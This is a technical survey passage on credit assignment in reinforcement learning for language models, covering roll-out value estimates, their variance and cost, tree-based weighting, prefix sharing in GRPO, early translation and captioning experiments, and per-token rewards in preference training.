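Roll-outs that use a different continuing model, sampling temperature, length limit or grader give a correct estimate of a different quantity, according to Zhang, who argues that researchers should state all of these when they report credit. In Zhang's analysis, a comparison between two actions is unbiased if both start from the same restored state and everything after them follows the same rules. Without a restored state, it can be impossible to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. Zhang constructs two situations with identical logs in which the same action raises the expected reward by 1/2 in one and lowers it by 1/2 in the other.

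Using value estimates from an older version of the model is a milder case of using estimates from a different model. When a trainer makes several updates on one batch, the estimates apply to the model that wrote the batch, not the updated one. PPO limits the resulting error by keeping the new model close to the old one, but this does not cover estimates stored from much earlier in training.

### Faults in resuming the text

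Computers round the numbers inside a language model, and the rounding depends on which other requests the hardware processes at the same time and on whether the model is reading a prefix or writing it. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how this rounding affects credit estimates. At tokens where the model had nearly chosen a different token, it compared the success of continuations after the chosen token with their success after the runner-up. It made this comparison three times with the same random seeds, twice by resuming the saved internal state from the original generation and once by feeding the text back in.

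Feeding the text back changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 34–49% of the cases where there was any credit to compare. Even the two runs from the saved state disagreed in 9–23% of cases. Most changes were between zero and a nonzero value, and reversals of sign made up at most about 6%. The average shift was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All disagreements disappeared with software that makes the rounding independent of the batch.

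These faults probably don't matter for training. Once rounding changes one sampled token, the rest of the continuation is in effect a new draw from nearly the same distribution, so this does about as much harm as changing the random seed. The faults do matter for research that picks out individual "critical" tokens. When Matteson selected the tokens with large estimated effects in the main experiment, the sets found by re-feeding and by resuming shared 68% of their combined tokens, while the sets from two resumed runs shared 84%.

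### How noisy the estimate is

With rewards of 0 and 1, each continuation is an independent trial with success probability $p$, so the variance of an estimate from $K$ continuations is $p(1-p)/K$. This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the standard error (the typical size of the error) is 0.25 for $K = 4$, 0.17 for $K = 9$ and 0.03 for $K = 256$. Kazemnejad and colleagues use nine continuations for training and 256 for the reference values they check the estimates against. The variance approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, which helps explain why they found smaller errors late in solutions, when less text remains to be generated.

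A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{V(s)(1-V(s)) + V(s')(1-V(s'))}{K}.$$

The table gives the resulting standard errors for the four-step solution, if the value at the start also comes from $K$ samples.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True change in value | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.65 | +0.15 |
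| Standard error, $K = 4$ | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Standard error, $K = 9$ | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Standard error, $K = 256$ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Four continuations are enough to detect the effect of the third step but give almost no information about the first. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.50, its estimated credit with $K = 4$ is positive 42% of the time, zero 27% of the time and negative 31% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half of that increase takes about 800 continuations from each end of the step. Most steps of a typical solution have an advantage near zero, so most of the nonzero credits estimated with a small $K$ are noise.

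Training can tolerate this noise because the credits need to be right only on average over many completions. Singh and colleagues found that the randomness of the continuations contributed just 4% of the average squared size of the update at $K = 4$. The rest came from sources that extra continuations don't affect, such as the update's signal, the choice of prompts and the completions the model sampled. Their method also adds the roll-out credit to GRPO's, which has an average squared size of about 1 by construction, whereas the variance of a difference between two estimates with $K = 4$ is at most 0.125.

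### What it costs

Five evenly spaced cuts divide an answer into six equal parts. If continuations end at about the same place as the original answer, generating one from each cut produces 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of an answer, or 2.5 answer-lengths in total. Generating four from each cut produces 10 answer-lengths. With the original answer, the total is 11, so the continuations make up 10/11, or 91%, of all generated tokens. With one continuation per cut, the share is 2.5/3.5, or 71%. Singh and colleagues measured almost exactly these shares.

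Sampling $K$ continuations from each of $m$ evenly spaced cuts takes about $mK/2$ extra answer-lengths of text. If the cuts come at fixed intervals, a longer answer has more cuts and longer continuations, so the number of extra tokens grows with the square of the answer's length. Cutting a 23,000-token answer every 100 tokens, with nine continuations per cut, would take about 1,000 answer-lengths, or 24 million tokens, to assign credit for one completion.

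Suppose a step changes nothing and the chance of success stays at 0.5. With a perfect baseline, the outcome alone gives the step a credit of +0.5 or −0.5, for an average square of 0.25. The roll-out credit with $K = 4$ has an average square of 0.125, so roll-outs halve the noise but require eleven times as much text. Using the same number of tokens to generate eleven times as many completions would reduce the variance of the average update by a factor of 11. Roll-outs remain less efficient in this case even with a larger $K$. The noise falls by a factor of $K/2$ while the text grows by a factor of $1 + mK/2$, so the improvement per token is always below $1/m$ of what additional completions would give.

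Roll-outs do much better than REINFORCE once the outcome is certain. Suppose the model has effectively solved the problem halfway through, so the value is 1 from there on. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.40 still gives every remaining token an advantage of +0.60, while roll-outs give exactly zero. Continuations from late prefixes are also short, so they take less compute to sample. Roll-outs should therefore help most with answers in which a few early steps settle the outcome and a lot of text follows.

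Roll-outs increase GPU time by a somewhat smaller factor than they increase the number of tokens generated, because the trainer never computes gradients for the discarded continuations and inference software can generate many of them at once.

### Where to cut

Every cut requires the same number of continuations, so trainers want to cut where the value is likely to have changed. Kazemnejad and colleagues cut between reasoning steps, which in practice they locate with rules such as line breaks. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) allows cuts anywhere, even mid-sentence. Its simplest rule cuts after a fixed number of tokens. A second rule counts only the tokens to which the model gave a low probability and cuts after a fixed number of those.

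There is a good reason for counting unlikely tokens. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by their probabilities. If the model wrote a token with probability $\pi$, then

$$V(s_t) = \pi\,V(s_{t+1}) + (1-\pi)\,V_{\text{other}},$$

where $V_{\text{other}}$ is the average value after the alternatives. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ from $V(s_{t+1})$ leaves $(1-\pi)\left(V(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{other}}\right)$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the token cannot change the value by more than $1-\pi$. A token with probability 0.99 moves it by at most 0.01, and fifty tokens in a row with probability 0.999 move it by at most about 0.05. Continuations sampled at both ends of such a stretch would mostly measure noise.

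A low-probability token can change the value but need not, since the model may be unsure only about whether to write "so" or "therefore". Guo and colleagues also offer a variant that gives a segment's credit only to its low-probability tokens.

The rule for where to cut an answer should not depend on the text after the cut. Suppose an answer's success depends on one choice, which the model gets right half the time, and a trainer cuts just after the choice in correct answers and just before it in wrong ones. The values at the cuts are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75, so the text before the choice seems to have raised the chance of success by 0.25 when it had no effect. Rules that work from left to right, including both used by Guo and colleagues, avoid this error. Dividing a finished answer into equal parts does not entirely avoid it, because the cuts depend on the answer's final length, but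 the error is probably small.

### Chains and trees

Guo and colleagues call the procedure described so far chain-based estimation. Each cut has its own continuations, which Kazemnejad and colleagues discard after scoring because the tokens in them have no step credits.

In a tree, the continuations branch again and become training data themselves. Suppose the model writes four versions of the first third of an answer, continues each in four ways for the second third, and finishes each of those in four ways. This gives 64 finished answers, and the value of each node is the average reward of the answers below it. The whole tree contains $4 + 16 + 64 = 84$ thirds of an answer, or 28 answer-lengths of text. Writing 64 separate completions and estimating the value of each at the same two cuts, with four continuations per cut, would take 320 answer-lengths.

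The saving is real, but the 64 answers are not independent samples. They share only four openings, so the tree explores far fewer ways to begin than 64 separate completions would. The value estimates can also be less precise than the number of answers implies. Each opening has 16 answers below it, which would give a standard error of 0.125 at $p = 0.5$ if they were independent. But if the second third of the answer fully determines the outcome, the four answers below each second-level node all succeed or all fail. The 16 answers then give no more information than four independent ones, and the standard error is 0.25.

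Trees also change how often each piece of text appears in the update. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prefix with three continuations. If the trainer adds up all the token gradients, the later text counts three times and the prefix once. The update then puts too much weight on the parts of the answer that have many branches, so the total is wrong even if every credit is correct.

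The correction is to divide the weight at every branching. The start of the tree has weight 1, and each branch $c$ below a node $p$ gets

$$W(c) = W(p)\,\alpha_{p,c}, \qquad \sum_{c}\alpha_{p,c} = 1.$$

With three equal branches, each gets a third of the weight of its prefix. Lu and colleagues prove that the weighted sum over the tree has the same expected value as the ordinary sum over a single completion. Each branch is a fresh sample from the model, so any weighted average of the branches below a node has the same expected value as one ordinary continuation from there. The proof begins at the ends of the answers and replaces the branches with that expected value, one level at a time, until it reaches the start.

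Lu and colleagues checked this on a frozen Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, comparing tree gradients with a reference computed from many separate completions. Without branching, the measured bias relative to the reference was 0.125, presumably because the reference itself used a finite number of completions. With fifteen extra continuations per tree, the unweighted gradient's bias rose to 0.488, while the weighted one's stayed near 0.125. With four trees per estimate, the unweighted gradient still had a cosine similarity to the reference of 0.947 (1 means the same direction), against 0.988 for the weighted one. The unweighted gradient multiplies the correct update for each prefix by a positive number, so it distorts the relative sizes of the updates but doesn't reverse any of them.

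In the same experiment, going from zero to fifteen extra continuations reduced the weighted gradient's mean squared error by only about a sixth, from 0.0285 to 0.0239. Doubling the number of separate completions would have halved the part of the error that comes from sampling.

### Choosing branches after seeing the results

The proof requires the trainer to fix the branches and their weights before sampling what follows. Suppose a prefix succeeds half the time, and the trainer samples a second continuation only when the first fails, then averages the two rewards. The estimate is 1 when the first continuation succeeds and averages $(0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25$ when it fails, so the overall average is 0.625 instead of 0.5.

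The search method of Lu and colleagues deliberately does something similar. It adds continuations where a critic predicts that the model could have done better, to find rare good answers. They bound the resulting bias, and the simpler version of the bound is $2pC$ plus the error from the critic, where $p$ is the fraction of trees that get extra branches and $C$ is the maximum size of the gradients. If every tree gets extra branches, the first term is $2C$, which is uninformative because any two gradients of size at most $C$ differ by at most $2C$.

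For text, they also credit a prefix with the reward of its best branch instead of the average. In the simplest case, with rewards of 0 and 1 and no critic, four continuations from a prefix with a 20% chance of success include at least one success 59% of the time, so the credit would be, on average, almost three times the prefix's true value. This credit is no longer an estimate of the prefix's value, but it can be useful when correct answers are rare, because it reinforces the opening of a newly found solution before the model can reliably finish it.

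### The estimates already inside GRPO

A group of ordinary completions is also a tree, which branches wherever two completions diverge. This helps explain why Sullivan and Koller's theorem about shared beginnings holds. In their example, three of six completions begin with the tokens J, K, L and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each receive 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability of J depends only on the prompt and on J, so it is identical in all three completions that begin with J. The update adds this gradient three times, each time multiplied by that completion's advantage, so the sum stays the same if we replace each of the three advantages with their average. The same is true for K and L, and for the tokens in any other shared beginning.

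The completions that start with JKL have an average reward of 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the whole group, so GRPO makes JKL less likely. The 0.33 is a roll-out estimate of JKL's value with $K = 3$, and it requires no extra sampling.

This result requires both of the theorem's assumptions. Some versions of GRPO divide each completion's loss by its length, so the same token has different weights in completions of different lengths. If the trainer makes several updates per batch, clipping can remove a token's positive credits and keep its negative ones, so averaging the credits first would give a different result.

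In a group of completions sampled for the same prompt, at least two almost always begin with the same tokens. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of six, only 12 of about 6,700 groups had no such overlap. With groups of 36, all 1,100 groups had some. However, a single shared token counts as overlap, and many models start almost every answer with the same few words. If two completions agree on each next token with probability 0.95, they are more likely than not to have diverged after 14 tokens, and only 0.6% of pairs still agree after 100. Sullivan and Koller found that the shared portion grew considerably as training converged, when the model had less left to learn.

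They consider it a flaw in these hidden estimates that the update for JKL counts three times, once for each completion that contains it, because this makes the opening of the best answer in the group less likely. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides the update for each token by the number of completions that share it. But by the weighting rule of Lu and colleagues, counting the update three times is correct. Each of the six completions has a weight of 1/6, and JKL has a total weight of 3/6 because half of the model's samples began that way. λ-GRPO no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward, and it gives rare openings more influence than they would normally have.

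λ-GRPO can still help. Sullivan and Koller built a toy task with four left-or-right choices, in which one path earns 1, the seven others with the same first move earn −1, and the remaining eight earn 0.7. A model that picks at random after the good first move averages −0.75, so GRPO is right to avoid that move for the current model. GRPO never settled on the best path, while λ-GRPO took it in 75% of attempts near the end of training. In four pairs of training runs on mathematics, λ-GRPO scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons, but some of the test sets had only 30 or 40 problems. If the improvement is real, it more likely comes from continuing to try rare openings than from better estimates of value.

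*LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) uses the tree of shared prefixes more directly, to train models that answer questions about speech. It groups finished completions by shared prefix and uses each group's average reward as the value of its prefix. By Sullivan and Koller's theorem, giving shared tokens that average would change nothing on its own. But *LEAF* also subtracts the value of the previous shared prefix, so text after a split gets credit relative to its own branch as well as to the whole group. It also divides the credit for a shared stretch by the square root of the number of completions containing it, a compromise between GRPO and λ-GRPO.

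Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that choosing cuts with the largest overlaps favors the earliest positions, where the text is often boilerplate. They therefore look for shared prefixes that end just before tokens to which the model gave low probability. These cuts are more useful, but the groups are smaller. Eight completions can form at most four groups of two or more at a cut, and if the true value is 0.5, an estimate from a group of two has a standard error of 0.35.

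## Early experiments on translation and image captioning

Researchers began asking how to reward unfinished text around 2015, with models that wrote headlines, translations and image captions. Developers trained these models to predict each word of a human-written text from the words before it, but judged them on whole texts the models wrote, using scores such as BLEU. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used REINFORCE to train directly on the final score in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They credited each word with the finished text's score, minus a learned baseline.

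REINFORCE never worked when training started from a random model, because with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, random text almost never earns a useful score. The MIXER method therefore starts with ordinary supervised training, then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each text, then to the last four to six, and so on until it covers the whole text. MIXER raised the BLEU score (out of 100) from 17.74 to 20.73 for German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 for image captioning.

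### Roll-outs for every word

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had no metric to optimize, so it trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell human text from the model's text. The reward was the discriminator's estimated probability that a text was human. Because the discriminator could judge only finished text, *SeqGAN* sampled several continuations after each token and used their average score as the token's credit. It did not subtract the value before the token, so even a harmful token gets positive credit. The method still works on average because the alternatives to that token get more credit.

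In a test on artificial sequences of 20 tokens, SeqGAN's error score was 8.74, against 9.04 for supervised training (lower is better). A version with BLEU as the reward scored 8.95. It also used roll-outs, so its difference from SeqGAN shows the benefit of the discriminator, not of the roll-outs. When Yu and colleagues cut the supervised training short, SeqGAN improved slowly and erratically. The discriminator easily recognized nearly everything the model wrote as artificial, including the continuations in the roll-outs, so almost every token got the same low credit.

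*Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation* (Tuan and Lee, 2018) compares SeqGAN with and without roll-outs. The model read up to ten digits and had to pick one and write the number of digits before it, the digit itself and the number of digits after it. Supervised training gave 87.07% correct answers, one discriminator score per answer gave 88.01%, and five roll-outs per token gave 88.55%. The roll-outs doubled the time per training step. For dialogue they increased it about fivefold, so Tuan and Lee left them out of that experiment. Training with a discriminator redesigned to score every prefix directly, without roll-outs, gave 90.94% on the digit task with almost no extra computation.

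### Image captions

*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) extended roll-outs to captioning. Its metrics could also score only whole sentences. CIDEr compares a caption's wording with human captions, while SPICE parses the caption and compares the objects and relations it mentions. SPIDEr combines the two with equal weight. Liu and colleagues averaged roll-outs after each word in the same way, but subtracted a learned baseline. Training took only about twice as long as supervised training.

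They compared this method with MIXER, using a mixture of four standard metrics as the reward for both. The table gives three of the resulting scores on the official test set.

| Training | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.947 | 0.251 | 0.294 |
| MIXER, original optimizer | 0.924 | 0.245 | 0.306 |
| MIXER, Adam with tuned settings | 0.991 | 0.258 | 0.317 |
| Roll-outs for every word | 1.013 | 0.257 | 0.332 |

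Changing MIXER's optimizer raised CIDEr by 0.067, and switching to roll-outs added another 0.022. The roll-out method also learned faster and more reliably. Liu and colleagues needed ten attempts with different settings to get MIXER's best result, while repeated runs of their own method gave similar scores. But it is unclear how much of the difference in speed came from the roll-outs, because their method also dropped MIXER's gradual schedule, which spent the first 500,000 steps repeating supervised training that the model had already received.

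The choice of terminal reward had more visible effects. Roll-outs estimate whatever score the trainer chooses, including its faults. Training on SPICE alone produced long captions that kept repeating phrases such as "on a city street", because SPICE largely ignores grammar. Human raters found 38% of the supervised model's captions acceptable. They also rated two models trained with roll-outs, and both did better. The one trained on SPIDEr beat the one trained on the four standard metrics by 4 percentage points, although it scored lower on those metrics.

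Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, training the same captioning model in several ways with the same settings. One way was the method from *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), which uses no critic and no roll-outs from partway through a caption. It rewards every word with the caption's score minus the score of the caption the model writes when it always picks the most likely word. This raised CIDEr (here on a scale where 100 equals 1.0 above) from 102.1 after supervised training to 112.7. The roll-out method of Liu and colleagues reached 113.9. Rewarding each word with the roll-out estimate after it minus the estimate before it, using five continuations per estimate, reached 115.4.

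A single reward per caption accounted for 10.6 of the 13.3 points gained, and credit for each word added the other 2.7. For a 16-word caption, generating five continuations per word produces about as much text as 40 extra captions. Gao and colleagues did not test how well the simpler method would perform with that much extra sampling. They found that using a single continuation per word, always choosing the most likely next word, scored 115.1, nearly as high as with five.

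Captioning researchers mostly kept using a single reward for the whole caption. According to the thesis *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021), self-critical training became the standard method. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, got better captions by changing only the baseline, without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses the mean reward of the captions sampled for the same image as the baseline, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

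### A near-tie in translation

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) is the most careful early test of shaping. Wu and colleagues trained Transformers, the network design that today's language models also use, on three translation tasks with 4.5 million to 24 million training sentence pairs. Each model completed supervised training before continuing with REINFORCE. They compared a single BLEU reward at the end of the translation with Bahdanau and colleagues' reward for each word, which is the change in the BLEU score of the text so far. They also compared training on translations sampled word by word from the model's probabilities with training on translations produced by beam search, which keeps the few most likely partial translations at every step. They ran each setting at least five times and averaged the BLEU scores.

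| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Beam search, terminal reward | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| Beam search, shaped reward | 27.04 | 34.28 | 24.47 |
| Sampling, terminal reward | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Sampling, shaped reward | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |

With sampling, reward shaping added 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 points. Replacing beam search with sampling added roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, which was statistically significant. Wu and colleagues attribute this gain to the greater variety of sampled translations, since beam search usually produces very similar ones.

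The near-tie is what the theory predicts. Wu and colleagues credited each word with the sum of the shaped rewards from that word on, so the shaping was only a baseline and could have helped only by reducing noise. Reducing noise another way didn't help either. A learned baseline changed the three scores by +0.02, −0.04 and +0.01. (The argument doesn't strictly cover beam search, because its outputs are not samples from the model, but shaping made little difference there too.)

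Wu and colleagues suggest that noise was low because the trained model puts nearly all its probability on a few translations. The formula for the gradient supports this. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each possible token, called a logit. If it writes a token that had probability $\pi$, the update to that token's logit is proportional to

$$c_t\,(1-\pi).$$

At $\pi = 0.99$, the update is a hundredth of the credit, so errors in the credit have little effect. But the useful part of the credit shrinks by the same factor, which may be why reinforcement learning gained at most 0.43 points over supervised training here. Mixing in some of the supervised objective added another 0.16 to 0.32 points. For Chinese–English, extra text in each language raised the supervised score from 24.29 to 26.13, far more than any choice of reward did.

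### Does the reward matter at all?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that pretrained translation models concentrate so much probability on a few tokens that reinforcement learning mostly makes those tokens even likelier.

In one simulation, a model chose a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. Choosing the best token gave a reward of 2, choosing any of the ten initially most likely tokens gave 1, and choosing any other token gave 0. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, because the model almost never sampled it. When the real translation model did not rank the correct token first, it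 ranked that token outside the top three about half the time.

In one experiment with roll-outs, a German–English translation model was rewarded with the average BLEU score of sampled continuations, and its own BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When this reward was replaced with a constant 1 for everything the model wrote, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward can change a model because these updates had no proper baseline. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, and every choice earns a reward of 1. Writing A raises A's logit by 0.1 (times the learning rate), and writing B lowers it by 0.9. The average change is zero, but nine updates out of ten raise A's logit. When a translation model is trained, most prefixes occur only a few times, so for most of them the large decrease never happens. Subtracting a baseline of 1 would make every update exactly zero,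 and Choshen and colleagues report that their model stopped improving when they subtracted a constant to bring the expected reward to zero. Outcome-only GRPO avoids this problem because a group with equal rewards has zero advantage.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the earlier experiments had left the model little to learn. They used BLEU rewards to train two translation models on TED talk subtitles. One model had already received supervised training on those subtitles, and the other on a different collection of texts. They ran each reinforcement learning experiment three times.

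| Training | Already trained on the subtitles | New to the subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples compared | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The constant reward made the second model more peaked than any other method, but did not improve its translations. With a lower learning rate, the average gain was just 0.09 points. BLEU rewards improved the translations by up to 6.7 points, so the reward clearly matters when the model still has something to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen, moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks. Their results don't explain why Choshen and colleagues gained 0.41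 points from a constant reward, which brought no improvement here even for the model already trained on the subtitles.

In the right-hand column, subtracting a running average added almost 2 points for the model that was new to the subtitles, whereas the learned baseline added nothing in Wu and colleagues' experiments. On unfamiliar text, shaping might therefore have helped more than it did in Wu and colleagues' near-tie. Kiegeland and Kreutzer didn't test shaping, since they gave each translation a single reward.

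### From twenty words to twenty thousand tokens

The baseline argument applies to text of any length, but the amount of noise depends on the length. The average translation in Ranzato and colleagues' data had about 18 words, while DeepSeek-R1's answers to competition problems average about 23,000 tokens. Suppose one token decides the outcome and all the others contribute equal amounts of pure noise to the update. The noise grows with the square root of their number, so it is about 4 times one token's contribution in a 20-token text and about 150 times in a 23,000-token one. Better credit assignment could therefore help much more in the long text. But the compute needed for roll-outs at fixed intervals grows even faster than the noise, with the square of the length.

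BLEU and CIDEr are graded metrics, so two imperfect translations usually get different scores, and even a weak model can learn which is better. In mathematics, a wrong answer normally gets zero, however close it was. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about tasks where nearly every attempt fails.

Today's models also start out strong, and work on training from human preferences repeats the idea that better credit assignment can improve little when a model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens. But in long answers, small uncertainties add up. A model that gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99 at every step will write its most likely 20-token sentence 82% of the time, but its most likely 500-token solution only 0.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore choose among many different solutions, even though each token is nearly certain.

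## Experiments on per-token rewards in training from human preferences

A program can compute BLEU for half a sentence, but no formula measures whether a chat answer is helpful. The score comes instead from a preference model, usually called a reward model. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training fits these scores to human rankings of pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula:

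$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If the first answer scores 1 point higher than the second, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The standard method then trains the language model with PPO, assigning the score to the last token and applying a KL penalty to every token.

Several groups have spread this single score over the tokens and reported large gains. According to the theory of shaping, some of their changes should not have affected the average update, so the gains from those changes need another explanation.

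### Scoring unfinished answers

The Bradley–Terry formula compares only finished answers. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can fit the rankings perfectly while giving any scores to unfinished answers. For instance, it could score every unfinished answer 0 and still score every finished one correctly.

The theorem describes what training permits, but real networks may behave better. A reward model uses the same weights for finished and unfinished text, so its prefix scores probably contain some information. Rashid and colleagues tested this without reinforcement learning. They froze a language model and used a reward model to steer its choice of tokens. For each likely next token, the reward model scored the text up to and including that token, and a multiple of this score was added to the token's log-probability.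 They compared an ordinary reward model with one they had trained further on pairs of prefixes, where the prefix of the preferred answer was labeled as preferred.

GPT-2 Large summarized Reddit posts, and a separate reward model graded the finished summaries. The average reward was −0.11 without steering. When the steered versions always chose the highest-scoring token, it was 1.57 with the ordinary reward model and 2.06 with the prefix-trained one. The ordinary model's improvement over no steering suggests that its prefix scores were not arbitrary. On dialogue, steering with either reward model gave −0.97, compared with −1.42 without steering. On English–German translation, steering with the ordinary model lowered BLEU from 31.7 to 29.4, while the prefix-trained model raised it to 33.2, but the error margins were about 3.5 points.

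Prefix training also gives the scores a clear meaning. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores determines the probability that the first prefix leads to the preferred answer of a pair. This is a kind of value estimate, but it applies to text continued by whoever wrote the answers in the dataset. The model in training may continue the text quite differently.

### Changes in the reward model's score

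*RED* uses an ordinary reward model and gives each token the change in its score:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t}).$$

*RED* uses the reward that Bahdanau and colleagues gave each translated word, with a learned score in place of BLEU. The token rewards add up to the score of the finished answer minus the score of an empty one, and the empty answer's score is the same for every answer to the prompt. *RED* is therefore reward shaping in the strict sense, and its claim that the optimal policy stays the same is correct, even if the prefix scores are arbitrary.

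The table gives average reward-model scores on test prompts. It includes a rival method based on attention weights, which the next part explains.

| Model and task | Before RL | PPO, terminal reward | PPO, attention weights | PPO, score changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, questions | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| LLaMA3, questions | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Qwen2.5, questions | −1.01 | 4.16 | – | 4.50 |
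| LLaMA, summaries | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| LLaMA3, summaries | −0.10 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5, summaries | −3.02 | 0.62 | – | 1.67 |

Some of these gains are very large for a method that only changes a baseline. The improvement was less consistent when GPT-4 judged the outputs. On questions, GPT-4 preferred the trained LLaMA's answer to the original model's 59.5% of the time with score changes and 33.5% with a terminal reward. On summaries by LLaMA3, the two rewards did about equally well, at 78.5% with score changes and 79.0% with a terminal reward.

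The critic is a likely explanation. These experiments used PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, so if the critic is untrained and predicts zero everywhere, the terminal reward reaches a token $k$ positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^k$. That weight is 36% at 20 tokens from the end, 8% at 50 and 0.6% at 100. The early part of a long answer therefore gets almost no credit until the critic has learned to predict the final score from a prefix. With *RED*, every token gets some credit immediately, mostly for the change in score over the next few dozen tokens. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that adding a potential is equivalent to starting the value estimates at that potential, so starting the critic as a copy of the reward model would probably give much the same benefit.

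If this explanation is right, the gain should disappear with RLOO, which has no critic. RLOO credits every token with the total reward, so shaping leaves its update unchanged. Consistent with this, *RED* changed the RLOO score for LLaMA's summaries only from 0.202 to 0.205, but it raised the score for questions from −0.079 to 0.253. Either the larger increase is ordinary variation between runs or the implementation credited tokens with something other than the total reward.

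Another experiment added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. The noise was as large as the normal spread of the rewards within an answer, yet training still beat PPO with a terminal reward, so accurate credit for individual tokens does not seem to be the main source of the gain.

*RED* was less successful with two competing reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, where the training reward was half the difference between their scores. This combined score rose from 0.50 to 0.65 with LLaMA and PPO, but fell from 7.66 to 7.50 with LLaMA3 and PPO, and from 0.24 to 0.11 with LLaMA and RLOO. In the last case, helpfulness rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but harm rose more, from 0.85 to 2.05.

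### Attention weights

A transformer builds its output from weighted averages over the tokens it reads. These attention weights give a rough indication of which tokens influenced the result. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use them to divide the score. Let $\alpha_t$ be the weight on token $t$ in the reward model's last layer when it computes the final score, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1 over the answer. Token $t$ then receives

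$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y),$$

and the last token also receives the remaining $(1-\beta)\,r(x,y)$. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

Chan and colleagues compared it with a terminal reward and with dividing the score equally among all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training, so faster learning also raises the numbers.

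| Task and model | Terminal reward | Equal division | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-J | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, equal division accounted for 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained, although it contains no information about which tokens matter. It also helped with long film reviews. When Chan and colleagues required reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, PPO with a terminal reward often found a good policy and then lost it, while every version with token rewards stayed stable. This again suggests that PPO benefits from receiving rewards sooner. Chan and colleagues did little tuning and acknowledge that other settings might have prevented some of the failures.

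They also claim that their method is potential-based shaping, where the potential is the final score times the attention weights up to that point. This is wrong, because a potential can depend only on the prefix, and both the score and the attention weights are unknown until the answer ends. Their weaker claim, that the best policy stays the same, is correct as a statement about the objective, because the token rewards add up to $r(x,y)$ for every answer.

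However, PPO no longer follows the gradient of that objective. It credits each token only with the rewards from that token on, which is valid if a token cannot affect earlier rewards. Here a token can affect earlier rewards, because it can change both the final score and how it is divided.

Dividing the score equally among tokens can make the update favour a worse answer because it is longer. Suppose a model has written nine tokens. It can finish with a tenth for a score of 1, or write eleven more for a score of 0.5. In the first case, the tenth token gets a return of 0.1. In the second, tokens 10 to 20 together receive 11/20 of the score, so the return at token 10 is 0.275. Attention weights can cause the same error when a continuation draws attention away from the earlier text.

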